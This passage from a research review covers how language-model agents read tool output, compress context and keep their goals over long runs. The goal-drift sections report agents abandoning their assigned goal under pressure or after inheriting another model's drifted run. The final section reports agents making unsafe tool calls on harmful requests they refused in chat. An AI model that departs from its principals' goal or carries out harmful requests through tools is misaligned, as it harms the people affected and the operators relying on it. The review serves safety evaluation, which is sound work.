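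As a remedy, they alternated RL with short periods of SFT, using correct solutions to tasks on which every attempt had failed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then averaged 20.0 per cent and the 1.7-billion-parameter model 23.3 per cent. Adding written reflections on the model's own runs raised the smaller model's average to 25.8 per cent but lowered the larger model's to 19.5 per cent. A single SFT stage before RL was less dependable, as it stabilised the smaller model but the larger one still collapsed to zero.

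### What random tool failures do to training

Tool feedback can also disturb training when its wording is familiar. Wu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (March 2026), using TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips with tools that look up flights, hotels and restaurants. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and made its tools fail at random, at rates from 0 to 10 per cent in different training runs. Each failed call returned the same short message naming the tool as unavailable. They then tested every model with working tools.

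At failure rates of up to 5 per cent, the final scores barely changed. At 10 per cent, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and its success rate clearly dropped. Wu and colleagues think the failures kept the agent from completing enough successful runs, so it had too few reliable rewards to learn from.

The step from 5 to 10 per cent might matter because a run makes several tool calls, and each one can fail. The example runs used for SFT averaged 9.2 calls. With that many calls, about 62 per cent of runs would avoid any failure at a 5 per cent rate ($0.95^{9.2}$), but only 38 per cent would at a 10 per cent rate ($0.9^{9.2}$).

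The model must soon have become familiar with the message. Training used 1,000 travel requests with eight attempts at each, and repeated the set five times, for a total of 40,000 runs. At the 10 per cent rate, the model would have read the message about 37,000 times. Noise in the environment can therefore make RL less stable even without a mismatch with pretraining data. The damage was milder than in SimpleTIR, though, and the model's output didn't collapse into nonsense.

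### Which models show the effect

| Study | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, base models | RL from a base model |
| Bai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B | RL with code |
| Dong and colleagues | Several, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Entropy and RL |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B | RL with and without SFT |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B | Entropy after SFT |
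| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | RL after SFT, with tool failures |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT | Entropy in finished models |

None of these studies shows the collapse in a frontier model. They show it only in Qwen models that are small by current standards.

Tool feedback appears to disturb larger models less. With an interpreter, the 32-billion-parameter base model's score on MATH-500 fell much less than the 7-billion-parameter one's. Wu and colleagues also compared ARPO with GRPO on TravelPlanner. ARPO's extra attempts after tool calls raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 30.1 to 37.5 per cent, but a 7-billion-parameter model did better with plain GRPO (62.8 per cent) than with ARPO (58.3 per cent).

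Tools can still make a larger model less accurate after training has finished. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B solved 80.3 per cent of the science questions in GPQA-Diamond without a harness, and between 66.2 and 77.8 per cent in three harnesses. But Gemma improved in one of the harnesses on all five benchmarks that score a final answer. When the researchers removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from OpenCode, Kimi-K2.6 solved AIME problems in 116 of 120 attempts, up from 104. This suggests that the tools or the instructions about them distracted the model, which is a different problem from unstable training.

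Earlier practice with tools may matter as much as size. SimpleTIR started RL from base models with no SFT on tool use, whereas agent developers usually do a good deal of it first. Yandex's experience with tool-use trajectories in pretraining also suggests that early practice makes RL more stable.

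## How well models read JSON and HTML returned by tools

The reinforcement-learning experiments couldn't separate trouble reading tool output from trouble writing what comes next. A more direct test is to ask a model a question about some tool output and check the answer. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues at IBM (2025) did this with real JSON responses and 15 models.

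### IBM's test of JSON responses

The researchers collected responses from six web services, which return data on hotels, hotel rooms, car rentals, flight seats, shoes and company filings. The responses average between 24,000 and 74,000 characters, depending on the service. The researchers wrote 50 question templates, each with a short Python function that computes the right answer, and used them to produce 1,298 questions. In 580 questions, the model has to look up a value. In 394, it has to list the entries that meet a condition, and in 324, it has to combine several entries, for example by counting them.

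One item concerned a trip from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki. This version is much shorter than the original, with simplified field names and an invented number for the second flight:

```json
{"from": "MUC", "to": "ARN", "totalTime": 18600,
 "legs": [
  {"flight": 1406, "from": "MUC", "to": "HEL", "totalTime": 9000},
  {"flight": 2210, "from": "HEL", "to": "ARN", "totalTime": 3600}]}
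```

A model was asked for the arrival airport of flight 1406. The correct answer is HEL, but the model gave ARN, the destination of the whole trip, because it read the right field at the wrong level. A filtering question on the same data could be which flights last more than two hours, and the answer would be flight 1406, at 9,000 seconds. An aggregation question could be how much time the trip spends in the air, which is 9,000 + 3,600 = 12,600 seconds. The figure of 18,600 seconds also includes the wait in Helsinki.

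Kate and colleagues prompted the models in two main ways. The model either read the response and answered directly, or wrote a Python function that the researchers ran on the response. To compute the total time in the air, the function needs little more than `sum(leg["totalTime"] for leg in trip["legs"])`. The researchers also tried adding a schema, which lists the response's fields and their data types. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for three of the models.

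| Model and method | Look up | Filter | Aggregate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct answer | 94.8 | 41.9 | 59.6 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, code | 65.3 | 50.0 | 72.2 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, code with schema | 78.8 | 64.2 | 78.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 91.4 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o, code | 72.6 | 63.7 | 74.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o, code with schema | 79.7 | 60.7 | 84.6 | 75.1 |
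| gpt-oss-120b, direct answer | 30.9 | 0.0 | 58.3 | 28.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, code | 78.3 | 60.4 | 88.6 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, code with schema | 86.4 | 67.5 | 96.6 | 83.2 |

Writing code helped nearly every model filter and aggregate, but ten of the 15 did better at look-ups when they answered directly. The paper's summary gives the difference between strategies as 3 to 50 per cent. In its full table of scores, the two strategies differ by 2 to 47 points without the schema and 3 to 55 points with it.

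The largest gaps are poor evidence of how well models read the data. Answers had to match exactly and responses were limited to 1,000 tokens, so a wordy model could fail even if it had understood the data. On about 500 questions whose correct answers averaged 6 characters, one reasoning model's responses averaged 1,044. Wordiness may also explain why gpt-oss-120b got no filtering questions right when it answered directly. But it doesn't explain all the errors, since no model reached 90 per cent even under the most lenient scoring.

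### Length, clutter and calculation

Judging by their look-up scores, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o could usually find a named field in tens of thousands of characters of JSON, so unfamiliarity with JSON is unlikely to be their main problem. Several of the IBM experiments suggest other causes.

Kate and colleagues tested the effect of length by merging records into JSON objects of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, all in the same notation. Over this range, accuracy fell by 7 per cent for GPT-4o and by 91 per cent for Mistral Large. They then moved the record containing the answer to different places in the longest objects. Accuracy varied by 5 per cent for GPT-4o and by 75 per cent for Mistral Large. Models tended to do better when the record came late in the object.

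In another test, the researchers used their own answer functions to cut each response down to the relevant parts, still in JSON. The average length fell from about 61,000 characters to 5,100, and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points. The cuts also removed fields that were easy to confuse, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the shorter length. The hotel-room responses, for example, had three different fields for a room's name. Deep nesting seems to have mattered less, since Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy showed no clear relation to it.

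Some questions also require work that would be hard in any format. A model that adds up 50 prices without writing down any working would probably make mistakes even if the prices were given in prose. When the researchers told models to reason step by step, most improved at filtering and aggregation but not at look-ups. With this prompt, direct answers beat code on aggregation for 10 of the 15 models, compared with five without it.

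These scores are from October 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models. Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026) turned IBM's code-writing method into a component for agents in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*. They reported an average improvement of 16 per cent, but this figure comes from the 2025 study. There appears to be no published rerun on current models.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) provides the closest newer evidence. It tested 14 models released up to July 2026 on function-calling tasks from BFCL. Adding a large amount of extra material to the context reduced accuracy with ordinary JSON tool calls by only 2.3 per cent on average. On chains of 12 or more dependent calls, models that wrote code to call the tools were up to 18.8 points more accurate than models that made JSON calls one at a time, but they had no such advantage on short chains.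 Long sequences of steps therefore still cause errors in newer models, but the test covers whole tasks and doesn't measure separately how well models read tool outputs.

### Writing answers in JSON is a separate problem

Several studies have found that models reason less accurately when they have to answer in JSON. Those results are about writing JSON, and a model with this problem could still read JSON well.

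Developers can enforce an output format with constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would break the format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that blocking tokens can't by itself make a correct answer less likely, provided the format permits that answer and the model's reasoning stays the same:

$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $P$ is its ordinary probability, $P_C$ is its probability under the constraint, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$. No $Z_t$ is above 1, so dividing by them never lowers the answer's probability. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.5, and at one step the model gives 0.2 of its probability to tokens that break the format. Blocking those tokens raises the answer's probability to 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. In tests on eleven open models,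 Nguyen and colleagues traced most of the apparent losses to differences in the prompts and the requested formats.

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that models gave a narrower range of answers when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON or XML, even when decoding was not constrained.

### The same information in different formats

The best test of whether an input format matters is to keep the information fixed and change only the notation. For example, the fact that flight 1406 arrives in Helsinki can be written as a JSON object (`{"flight": 1406, "to": "HEL"}`), two lines of YAML, a table row or an English sentence.

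McMillan described a retail database in four notations and asked 11 models to write queries for it, using file tools to search the description (*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, 2026). Average accuracy was 75.4 per cent with YAML, 74.9 with Markdown, and 72.3 with both JSON and TOON, a compact notation designed for language models. These differences were not statistically significant. The gap between the best and worst formats was 2 to 5 points for the three strongest models and 10 to 20 points for the five open-weight models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 71 per cent with Markdown and 51 with JSON.

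TOON is so new that few models can have seen much of it in training, and some searched the file for patterns from SQL, JSON and YAML before they found one that worked. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16 searches for a query that took 3 with YAML. Claude Opus 4.5 never needed more than four tool calls on a database of the same size. The unfamiliar notation made the weaker model less efficient, but McMillan gave the models no guidance on TOON, and a short example in the prompt might have prevented this.

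*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested TOON and a similar notation, TRON, inside agent loops. In one condition, the models read tool definitions and results in the new notation but still wrote their calls in JSON, so the change affected only reading. With TRON, the average scores of five open-weight model configurations ranged from a 3-point gain to a 14-point loss. Mistral Small's score on part of BFCL fell from 89 per cent with JSON to 53 per cent with TOON, but it gained 13 points on another benchmark. The BFCL tasks in this study required only one round of calls, so the drop must come from reading tool definitions, not results.

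No common format is consistently best. In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of tables from telecommunications documents, most models did best with HTML, but Llama models did slightly better with Markdown. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), 7 of 11 agents did better with HTML, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did better with Markdown. In *T2R-bench* (2025), three older models wrote reports from tables, and all scored highest with Markdown. *LTEM* (2026) found small differences on simple tables, where five models averaged 81 per cent with CSV and 78 per cent with LaTeX, but the rankings were less stable on real tables.

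*TeleTables* and *OfficeQA Pro* suggest that models prefer different formats because their training data differs. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) gives a similar explanation and advises developers to test formats for each task. None of these sources compares the preferences with measured amounts of training data. Layout can also matter independently of training data. In *TABQAWORLD* (2026), JSON did slightly better than LaTeX and Markdown, apparently because it repeats the column names in every row, so a model reading a long table doesn't have to refer back to the header.

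Prose doesn't have a reliable advantage either. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a software design described in prose or in one of several structured notations. In only 15 trials, prose scored 8.42, and the best notation scored 8.50 but used 2.4 times as many tokens. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, found a clearer difference. A 20-billion-parameter classifier classified 96.8 per cent of 927 prompts correctly when given a security policy in prose, and 90.7 per cent when given the same policy in JSON. But a policy is a set of instructions, and prose may not have the same advantage for data.

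The software around a model can also cause large differences between formats. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, uploaded the same content as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV to four companies' document services. On medical exam questions, accuracy with CSV was 52 points lower than with plain text in OpenAI's service, which used GPT-4o, but only 1 point lower in Google's, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each service extracts and rearranges files differently before the model reads them, so the test can't show how well the model itself reads each format. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that the software for converting JSON tool definitions to compact formats had dropped some of the information. Fixing this raised a BFCL score from 74.7 to 77.0 per cent. Without the fix, the lower score might have looked like difficulty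 with the format. Midtraining also used nine combinations of formats for tool definitions and calls.

Format should matter most to base models, which have had no post-training on a particular template. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave such models the first steps of another model's run and let them continue it. A mixture of Markdown and XML produced more stable runs than pure JSON, XML or Markdown. The researchers think the mixture resembles the structured text and shell logs in pretraining data. Their 30-billion-parameter model solved 10.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks before its training included any agent trajectories, so it could already make some use of an agent's context. After the next stage, which added trajectories and raised the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, it solved 27.3 per cent. Either change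 could have caused the gain.

### How browser agents read web pages

A browser agent can receive a page in several forms. Take an invented shop page on which a cookie notice covers the button for buying something:

```html
<div style="position:fixed; z-index:9">
  <button bid="50">Accept cookies</button></div>
<div style="z-index:1">
  <button bid="51">Add to basket</button></div>
```

The `bid` numbers let the agent say which element it wants to click. The `z-index` values show that the notice lies on top. A cleaned document tree might keep only the two `button` elements. An accessibility tree, in the style of the web-agent benchmark *TimeWarp* (2026), would list them without tags:

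```
[50] button 'Accept cookies', clickable
[51] button 'Add to basket', clickable
```

Both shorter forms omit the fact that one element covers the other. A screenshot shows the overlap directly, but the model then has to match the screenshot to the numbered elements. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field that took more than 100 lines of HTML and only a few lines in the accessibility tree, but warns that the tree is less dependable on sites whose developers don't follow accessibility guidelines.

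Early web agents used shortened pages largely because their models' context windows couldn't hold the full HTML. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, tested whether this still helps. Their agents attempted 330 office tasks, such as filtering lists and ordering items, on the business platform ServiceNow. For GPT-5.1, the average input per step was 6,720 tokens with the accessibility tree, 7,446 with the tree and a screenshot, and 56,653 with HTML. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

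| Model | Tree | Tree and screenshot | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 55.8 | 59.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 49.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large reasoning budget | 45.5 | 48.5 | 56.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 46.7 | – | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 46.4 | – | 27.6 |

The stronger models did better with HTML, even though it was more than eight times as long as the tree and text extraction removes the tags from most web pages in pretraining corpora. With HTML, the agents less often tried to click elements that were blocked by others, perhaps because they used the `z-index` values, but Enomoto and colleagues didn't test this by removing those values. HTML led the weakest model in the table, gpt-oss-20b, to try to use nonexistent elements more often. It had the same effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash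 with a small reasoning budget, but not with a large one. This suggests that the weaker models made these errors because they had trouble keeping track of a long page, rather than because they couldn't read HTML.

HTML and the accessibility tree contain different information, so the researchers also kept the content fixed and changed only the notation. They showed the hierarchy of each page either with tags or with indentation:

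| Model and content | Tags | Indentation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HTML | 56.7 | 48.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, HTML | 38.8 | 26.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, HTML | 27.6 | 14.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, accessibility tree | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, accessibility tree | 48.2 | 46.4 |

Replacing the tags in HTML with indentation lowered scores by 9 to 13 points. For the much shorter accessibility tree, the difference was only 2 to 3 points, which could be chance. The larger drop may come from unfamiliarity, since models rarely see HTML that has lost its tags but kept its layout details. But closing tags also mark exactly where each element ends, which is harder to track from indentation alone over tens of thousands of tokens.

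## What happens when old tool output is removed from long runs

The tests of JSON and HTML mostly measured how well models use tool output they have just received. In a long run, an agent's context also contains output from dozens of steps earlier. If this old output interferes more with the model's work as it builds up, agents should do better without it. Harnesses often remove old output anyway to save money, so researchers can compare agents that keep it with agents that don't.

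### Masking and summarising old output

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues tested three ways of handling old tool output in SWE-agent in *The Complexity Trap* (2025), using all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with up to 250 turns each. The 84 per cent share of tool output mentioned earlier came from their preliminary runs with GPT-4.1-mini. Because that share was so large, old output was the obvious text to cut.

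One version of the agent kept everything. Another masked old output, which means that the harness replaced it with a short placeholder:

$$o'_i = \begin{cases} \text{placeholder} & \text{if } i < t - M \\ o_i & \text{if } i \ge t - M \end{cases}$$

Here $o_i$ is the tool output from turn $i$, $t$ is the current turn, and $M = 10$ is the number of recent turns left whole. The model's reasoning and tool calls stayed in the context. In a longer version of the invented session, the error trace would shrink to a line such as `Previous 24 lines omitted`, but the edit from `qty` to `quantity` would remain.

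In the remaining version, a model summarised 21 old turns at a time, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and left the last 10 turns unchanged. This method resembles compaction in commercial harnesses, except that it starts after a fixed number of turns.

| Model | Solved: all kept | Solved: masked | Solved: summarised | Cost per task (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12, $0.55, $0.50 |
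| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51, $0.46, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29, $0.61, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41, $0.18, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56, $0.24, $0.25 |

Masking cut the cost by more than half in four of the five configurations. Chance could explain all the differences in solve rate in the first four rows, but Gemini with thinking had statistically significant drops of 4.0 points with masking and 9.0 points with summaries. The second row is weak evidence either way because half of those runs ended within about 15 turns, and the harness wrote no summary before turn 31.

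The agents also ran longer with summaries. Gemini without thinking averaged 50 turns with everything kept, 44 with masking and 52 with summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. They also tried asking the summariser to criticise the agent's progress, but runs became even longer and the agents solved no more tasks.

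### What the similar solve rates show

By the end of a 50-turn run, masking has removed about 40 of the 50 tool outputs. If tool output is 84 per cent of each turn, that is roughly two-thirds of the text the turns have added. If that text had been doing serious harm, removing it should have clearly raised solve rates. The largest gain from masking was 2.8 points, for Gemini without thinking, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.8 to 6.4. Old tool output may therefore lower solve rates by a few points, but a large effect is unlikely on these tasks.

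The old output can't have been helping much either, except for Gemini with thinking. By the time the harness masks a file, the model has read it and often written down what it found, and it can open the file again. The solve rates measure only the net effect, so a small benefit and a small harm could cancel out.

Masking is also a poor test of whether models misread unfamiliar text, because every output stays in the context for about ten turns and any misreading probably happens during that time. The experiment can still detect harm from accumulated output.

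How much recent output an agent needs depends on the harness. When Lindenbauer and colleagues ran Gemini in OpenHands on 50 tasks, it did much worse with a ten-turn window. It did as well as with summarising only after they tuned the window's length, which included trying 58 turns. SWE-agent deletes failed attempts with syntax errors from the history, while OpenHands keeps them, so ten turns in OpenHands can contain much less useful information.

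### What a shorter context has to keep

More recent methods shorten tool output before it enters the context, which avoids a hidden cost of masking. When a harness changes earlier text, the model has to process everything after the change again, and this costs more than reusing text it has already processed. *CoACT* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one method of trimming old steps used 44 per cent fewer tokens but cost 11 per cent more.

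CoACT trains a small model to compress output without changing what the agent does next. For each tool output in the training data, a larger model writes eight shorter versions. The agent chooses its next action after reading each version, and the method discards versions that lead to a clearly different action than the full text does. The shortest remaining versions become training examples. Checking the next action takes much less compute than finishing the run, and if every action stays the same, the result does too.

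The researchers tested CoACT and several alternatives on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

| Treatment of the context | Solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 57.0% | 92.6 | 3.80 million |
| CoACT | 60.5% | 77.5 | 2.43 million |
| CoACT trained without the next-action check | 50.0% | 80.5 | 2.61 million |
| LLMLingua-2, a general text compressor | 50.0% | 195.0 | 10.33 million |
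| Whole old steps dropped | 50.0% | 106.2 | 2.27 million |

LLMLingua-2 scores each token and drops those that seem least important. With this compression, the agent needed more than twice as many steps, probably because it had to look up information that LLMLingua-2 had removed, and it used nearly three times as many tokens in total.

Unlike masking, the method in the last row also removed the agent's own reasoning and tool calls. The lower score suggests that an agent needs a record of what it has done more than it needs old tool output. But the loss may be partly noise, because 7 points is only 14 tasks, and dropping old steps while also using CoACT gave this model its highest score, 62.0 per cent.

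Averaged over three models, CoACT used 33 per cent fewer tokens and solved 71.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 69.0 per cent with the full text. Chen and colleagues think two of the models improved because CoACT removed irrelevant material that had distracted them. Irrelevant text can be a problem even when it is familiar, since a long Python file can distract a model trained on millions of them.

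Some parts of tool output must be kept exactly. In preliminary experiments for *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prose and code remained usable after heavy compression, but changing one character in a path, identifier or checksum could make a later action fail. The paper gives no figures for those experiments, but its main results support the claim.

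The method merges groups of tokens into "soft tokens", which are vectors inside the model that don't correspond to any word. To choose what to merge, it uses a running memory that some models build up as they read. In simplified form, it computes

$$\chi_i = \frac{\lVert v_i - \hat{v}_i \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

where $v_i$ is the information that token $i$ adds to the memory and $\hat{v}_i$ is what the memory already predicted. A low value marks the token as redundant. A further check makes sure that the memory still holds the information at the end of the tool output. Separate rules protect numbers, identifiers and other exact values from merging.

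The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B on AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps. It solved 32.1 per cent of tasks with the full text and 33.3 per cent with soft tokens. Without the protection for exact values, it solved only 20.8 per cent and wrote 27 per cent more than it did with the full text. When the method deleted the redundant tokens outright but kept the exact values, the score was 32.7 per cent, so the agent evidently didn't need the redundant text. The values it needed are often the hardest to predict, like the git hashes discussed earlier, so high loss on a piece of tool output can be a sign that the agent must keep it exactly.

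In *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a web-search agent's text results with a few vectors inserted directly into the model's input. As text, the search results had made up 96.7 per cent of the context by the fourth step. With the vectors, the agent used 70 to 89 per cent fewer tokens and gave better answers on all four question sets. No pretraining document contains such vectors, so their format is further out of distribution than any JSON. They worked because the researchers had trained the compressor that produced them to preserve the agent's next action, while leaving the agent itself unchanged. An unfamiliar format therefore need not harm an agent if part of the system has been trained to fit it to the model.

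### Losing the goal over a long run

SWE-bench runs end when the agent submits a fix. Some other tasks continue for much longer, and early agents often did worse as they went on. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent ran a simulated vending machine, and its performance often declined even though each part of the job was simple. *AutoVend* (2026) describes two successors: Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a whole year, and an Arena version in which several agents compete. The paper also points out that an agent's final result reveals little about why it succeeded or failed. Experiments that change one part of the history are more useful for finding causes.

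Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. The agent managed a simulated share portfolio and had to prioritise either profits or low emissions. Its drift score was the share of the budget it invested in line with the goal in a baseline run, minus the same share in the test run. For example, if the shares were 80 and 60 per cent, the score would be 0.2.

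In the hardest tests, the agent first pursued the opposite goal temporarily and then had to return to its original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its original goal almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents received news stories and emails pressing them to abandon profit for lower emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift.

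The results changed when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal consistently. The two tests used the same kind of market data and tools, so the format of the tool output can't explain the difference, and the earlier agent's decisions are a much better explanation.

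Some of the behavior counted as drift was milder than losing the goal. In a version with a temporary goal, several models bought the right shares with new money but failed to sell the old ones. A more explicit prompt about using the whole budget removed nearly all of GPT-5 mini's drift in the takeover test, which suggests it had misunderstood the instruction. The researchers ran each condition only ten times. The effect of an inherited history was quite different in a second setting, a hospital emergency room. The tests predate the current leading models.

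### Length on its own

A failure at step 200 of a long run could come from the run's length, the program output in it, or the model's own earlier choices. Ordinary long-context tests don't separate these causes. According to *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), most consist of questions about long documents, without tool results or the model's earlier decisions.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of length by placing filler between a problem and the question about it. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy had fallen by 24.2 per cent. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only spaces, and when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that the only change was the greater distance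 between the relevant text and the question.

The effect varied a good deal between models. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on a set of school mathematics problems, while a Gemini model gained 6.2. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that length can lower scores even without strange or distracting content.

Length explained much less of the goal drift. Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. With one exception, drift scores were substantially lower than in the real runs, and they rose only slightly as the message grew. The original instructions were equally far back in both cases, so their distance wasn't the main cause.

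### Mistakes that the model copies

Even a small error rate limits how long an agent can work. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never recovers from a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success is

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that real runs can be much shorter because the accuracy of each step falls as the run goes on. The models tested looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

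To find out why, they wrote artificial histories with different numbers of wrong answers. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as they added errors, with length and format unchanged. Larger models were no less prone to this copying, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. That may help explain why Gemma 4 escaped its loops of failed edits much more often with reasoning on.

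An error about the state of a task can persist in the same way. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a series of 400 records. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a line with the correct count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. A wrong value in a compaction summary could also persist, because every later step would build on it.

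Models may copy the style of their history as well as its content. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), researchers shortened a model's earlier reasoning and had the model continue from it. The continuation was typically 39 per cent shorter than with the original reasoning. When they instead paraphrased the reasoning at about the same length, the continuation was 0.7 per cent longer.

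### The content of tool output at equal length

Evidence about the content of tool output is harder to find. *LOCA-bench* (2026) keeps an agent's task fixed and enlarges the environment, so describing the environment takes more tool output. *Context as an Environment* (2026) gives the range as 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The benchmark shows how agents handle more tool output, but it can't separate the effects of length and content because both increase together.

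*AgentLongBench* (2026) found that models did worse when the answer was inside dense tool logs, even when the total context was no longer. It attributes this to the difficulty of finding and matching the right fields, which could make dense logs hard to read even for a model trained on many of them. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) also found that the kind of padding text in an agent's context could affect performance, and that refusal rates shifted as the padding grew.

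In Serval's counting task, a small amount of extra text caused errors. A block of irrelevant text before each record raised the prompt at step 100 from about 5,900 to 6,700 tokens, and the count failed in all 20 runs. In a shorter version of the test, it failed in 15 of 20 runs. Adding a line with the correct count prevented every failure, but with neutral filler of the same length, 19 runs still failed.

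The irrelevant block contained both prose and made-up codes. A shorter block that only listed codes caused the first error sooner, at a median of step 18 instead of step 114. Lists may therefore disrupt a model more than prose does, but the two blocks also differed in other ways, and Serval's follow-up test was inconclusive. The model was small and wasn't allowed to reason, and its task was artificial.

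Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs in the temporary phase with random strings. Drift increased with the number of replaced turns. But an agent that imitated the strings would stop calling tools, which counted as maximum drift, so the result is mainly evidence about copying. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

No published experiment appears to have replaced the tool output in a long run with prose of equal length while leaving everything else unchanged. Such a test would have to preserve every path and number exactly, because a small error could do more damage than the change of format. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* shows the risk. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning, rather than tool output, reduced the number of correct results from 68 to 59 out of 69, even though the length stayed within 10 per cent of the original.

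## Why models that refuse in chat may comply when they have tools

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and for years they checked this mainly by reading the models' written replies. Early tests of browser agents showed that the refusals don't always carry over to actions. In one test, described in *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat. AgentHarm, a 2025 benchmark, then gave researchers a common set of harmful agent tasks. More recent studies change one part of the context at a time, so they can help show whether unfamiliar input causes models to comply.

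### The same request with and without tools

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, tools with ordinary wording, and tools with wording that put more pressure on the model. The tools could, for example, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. Short programs checked every tool call against 20 rules, such as a ban on acting without a required approval.

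The main measure covers only requests that the model refused in chat:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools}}{\text{refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, or 52 per cent.

| Model | Refused in chat | Gap, ordinary wording | Gap, pressured wording |
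|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
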